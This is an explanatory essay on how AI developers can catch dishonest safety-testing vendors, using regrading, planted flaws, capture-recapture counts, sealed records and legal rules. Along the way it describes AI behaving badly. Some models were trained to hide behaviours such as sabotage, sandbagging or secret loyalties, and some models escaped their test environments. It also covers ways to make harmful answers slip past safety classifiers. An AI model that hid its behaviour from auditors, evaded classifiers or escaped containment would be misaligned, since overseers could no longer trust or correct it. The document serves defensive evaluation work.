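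A classifier's verdict can depend as much on how an answer is written as on its content. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote answers as stories, the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, although a human annotator's verdicts did not change. A vendor that writes the test prompts could ask for stories. When the researchers put harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard missed every harmful one. A vendor could add such text if the developer had no copy of the original answers to compare.

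### Who holds the transcripts

Regrading works only on genuine transcripts, so the developer should record sessions on its own servers instead of relying on the vendor's files. The developer can then see any sessions the vendor discarded or answers it edited. It can also search the log for successful attacks missing from the vendor's report, which is probably the best check on a red-teamer who finds a weakness and keeps it secret.

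Logs also provide a rough measure of effort. To estimate how long people worked on its classifier bounty, Anthropic divided the programme into blocks of time and counted those in which a participant sent a query. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it chose the block length to match the hours participants reported in a survey, and those reports may be too high. Any exaggeration would carry over into the estimate, but the method would still expose a vendor that billed for 20 hours and sent queries during only two.

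Message counts can overstate how much a red team tested, because some messages may contain no attack. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one language model to attack three others in 15 conversations. The attacking model refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks than the other two models and may have looked more resistant than it was. In earlier trial runs, the attacker gradually drifted from its task after about 15 turns and started thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. A log of 30-turn conversations like these would look like a thorough campaign to anyone who hadn't read it, just as the Irregular transcripts had seemed unremarkable.

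### Planted flaws

A developer can test how much thought a red team puts into its attacks, which logs don't record, by giving the team a version of the model with a planted flaw and checking whether the team finds it. The flaw can be any weakness that the developer already knows about and will repair before release, such as a jailbreak its own staff recently discovered. The main drawback is that the repair is delayed, and there is also some risk that a tester leaks the method.

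Suppose that honest testers have a 60% chance of finding each of five planted flaws, independently of the others. The probability that they find none is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A report that mentioned none of the five would be good evidence that something was wrong, although the team might be lazy or poorly equipped rather than dishonest.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 60%, and published exercises suggest that honest searchers often do worse. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly serving a foreign power, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%.

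At a detection rate of 35.5%, an honest search would miss all five flaws about 11% of the time, and the developer would need to plant 11 flaws to bring that chance below 1%. Detection rates also vary widely between flaws. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Finding an easy flaw therefore shows that the testers did some work, but they may miss a hard one even if they searched honestly.

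Discoveries of flaws may not be independent either. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which tested how well language models find security flaws in code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file contained one and 39% when each contained nine. If testers of AI models also tend to stop after a few successes, five flaws in one model would be harder to find than five spread over several assignments.

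Before blaming a vendor, the developer also has to make sure that the flaw is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) considered 13 of the AuditBench models for its experiments and set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and it had to show the behaviour more often than an unmodified model, by more than 20 percentage points even at the low end of the 95% interval. Only seven of the 13 models met both conditions.

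Skilled people can also fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which a team with 160 working hours tried to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. In the first phase, the team classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not hiding anything.

In a more successful test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who did not know which models were which, correctly classified all five within two hours. The auditor's summaries and average scores had revealed only one saboteur. Its notes on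 individual conversations had usually described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into a report. A vendor could therefore encounter a planted flaw and unintentionally fail to report it. The developer would need the vendor's transcripts to distinguish this from concealment.

#### When the vendor recognizes the test

A corrupt vendor that can spot the planted flaws will report them all and withhold other findings as it likes, leaving the developer more trusting than before. The vendor may recognise a hidden behaviour trained into the model because it looks artificial, and may already have a jailbreak from last year's model in its files. Weaknesses that the developer's own staff recently found in the same model make more convincing plants, but staff tend to find the easier ones first.

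A developer could also check safety ratings by mixing known violations into a vendor's batch. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar test for search engine evaluation in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They would slip deliberately wrong labels into the work of people who check a language model's judgments, to see whether those people are paying attention. Suppose the developer adds 20 violations and an honest vendor would catch 80% of them, or 16. A vendor that hid three quarters of all violations would flag five. An honest vendor would flag five or fewer in less than one in a million batches.

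Dietz and colleagues also warn that a secret stops protecting an evaluation once a language model can guess it. If the added violations came from an older model, or were much cruder than the rest, a vendor's software could pick them out. The developer should take the added violations from the new model's own answers and keep changing them. An employee who falsifies labels by hand would have to recognize every one to avoid detection.

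### What two teams' findings reveal

When two red teams test the same version of a model separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method to count animals they cannot see all at once. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and five are on both lists. A found a third of B's flaws. If B's list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, A probably found about a third of all the flaws, so the total is

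20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists contain 30 different flaws, which leaves another 30 that neither team reported.

If A withholds half of its findings at random, it reports ten, and the overlap falls to two or three. The estimate stays about right on average, because 10 × 15 / 2.5 is also 60. The developer knows about fewer flaws but can still tell that many are missing.

If A withholds ten flaws that B did not find, the overlap remains five and the estimate becomes 10 × 15 / 5, or 30. The combined list now has 20 flaws, so the developer thinks 10 are left when there are really 40. A can do this without seeing B's report by withholding the flaws that were hardest to find, which B probably missed and which a dishonest tester would most like to keep. Withholding easy ones would backfire because B probably found them too, and a smaller overlap raises the estimate.

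The method relies on several assumptions even when everyone is honest. The model must not change between the tests, the teams must work independently, and somebody must correctly decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. Every flaw should also be about equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious weaknesses, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Small numbers also make the estimate less certain. In the example, one more shared flaw would lower it to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75.

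Software engineers have studied this method for decades as a way to decide whether to inspect a document again. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, examined the case that matters most here, since few developers would hire more than two teams for the same job. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low. A developer with two teams should therefore treat the result as a minimum, which can justify more testing but is a poor reason to stop.

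### Blinding, fixed plans and sealed records

Some measures make corruption harder. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because raters can often recognize a model's style. A developer can also hide the pass limit and mix in answers from older models, so that the vendor doesn't know which labels matter or how many it would have to change. In the 1,000-answer example, a vendor that wanted the model to pass and thought the limit was 3% would relabel ten violations, but the model would still fail if the actual limit were 1%.

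Fixing the test plan in advance makes other tricks visible. The plan can list the questions, the number of attempts, the grading scheme and the rules for excluding a participant or an unclear answer. A vendor that later drops three raters for poor quality must then cite the rule that excludes them. Red-teamers need some freedom to follow up surprises, so the plan might fix a minimum set of attacks and leave the rest of the time open, although a dishonest team could still waste that time.

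To detect later tampering, the developer can keep a cryptographic hash of every label and transcript, computed at submission. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one label in the file produces a different string. If an intruder later altered labels in the vendor's database, the hashes of the altered files would no longer match the ones the developer kept.

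Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, go further and protect the evaluation while it runs. They use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. The procedure has four steps:

1. The enclave starts up and produces a signed statement of exactly which software it is running.
2. The developer checks the statement and sends in its model in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the grading program.
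3. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
4. It publishes the record in a public log, without revealing the model or the questions.

Users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, which prevents a developer from submitting a safer model than the one it sells. The auditor also cannot change the score or secretly drop the hardest questions.

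The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model, compressed to fit in memory, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, which was also about 100 times as fast. They expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could bring the extra cost down to about five times. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon.

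An enclave can guarantee that a program graded the answers as written, but not that a person who gave a safety rating believed it. If a bribed expert scores a model's help with a weapon as 2 instead of 4, the enclave will seal the 2 and prove that nobody has changed it since. These records therefore protect well against an intruder who edits results, somewhat against a manager who does, and hardly at all against a dishonest rater. Hashes of human ratings have the same limit, and neither method can reveal that a red team decided not to try an attack.

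### Rules for relying on vendors

A developer can limit the harm by never letting one vendor's clean result decide a release. A bad result from any tester could be enough to delay the launch, while a good one would count only if it agreed with other evidence, such as the developer's own tests or a second vendor's. A false alarm could then delay a launch, but it would at least include a reported problem that the developer can check. The second vendor needs its own raters and systems. It also helps if the manager who wants to launch does not choose or pay the vendor. The back-checks in Gujarat suggest paying testers more when later checks confirm their results.

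Few companies had promised in writing to have anyone check their safety work in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

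#### Controls after the summer of 2026

After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic introduced practices for outside hacking tests, mainly to keep the model contained. One of them requires each task to have a solution. This rule could also expose a vendor that chose impossible tasks so that it could report failures, as long as someone other than the vendor checked the solutions.

The practices apply to tests that partners run with their own software, not to people who rate ordinary answers or take part in uplift trials. They do not include regrading or planted flaws. Anthropic says it will refine them and extend them beyond evaluations, starting with partners who use Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking.

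In August, OpenAI promised to review its own approach to outside testing within weeks. The review was to cover how the company identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a test, and clarify procedures for reporting incidents. The plan was also a response to models that had left their test environments. Neither company's announcement addressed vendors that might falsify results.

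#### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators alongside the developer's own staff, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

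Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who visits once a year will usually arrive too late to affect a particular launch, but could ask whether the developer keeps its own transcripts and how often it regrades a vendor's work. That would make AI oversight a little more like the inspections that caught the Hyderabad laboratory.

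California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A developer whose framework promised to regrade a sample of every vendor's safety ratings might be fined for skipping the check. The rule may also discourage companies from making such specific promises.

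### Corruption that can survive every check

A developer that used all of these measures would probably catch a vendor that falsified many safety ratings, and would have a good chance of catching one that invented comparison ratings. Uplift trials would still be much harder to check, because regrading cannot reveal which participants held back or secretly used a chatbot.

The developer could add a group that uses an older model whose effect it has already measured, as Anthropic did in the virology trial for Mythos Preview. If the older model helped this group much less than it helped participants in the previous trial, the vendor might have recruited unsuitable people or supervised them badly. Another group of 12 biologists with 16 hours each would add 192 hours of specialist work. The comparison would fail if the vendor knew who had the new model and let only those people put in less effort.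 It would also be imprecise with groups this small, since the average can shift by chance when different people take part. Someone from the developer could sit in on the sessions, but would have trouble telling whether a participant was really stuck or just pretending.

The other large gap is attacks that a tester deliberately holds back. Planted flaws and query records can expose a red team that does almost no work, and a search of the developer's logs can turn up a successful attack that the team left out of its report. But a more careful tester could notice a promising weakness and wait until after the launch to try it from an ordinary customer account. The log would look the same as that of an honest tester who never had the idea, so the developer's best hope would be that another team found the weakness first.
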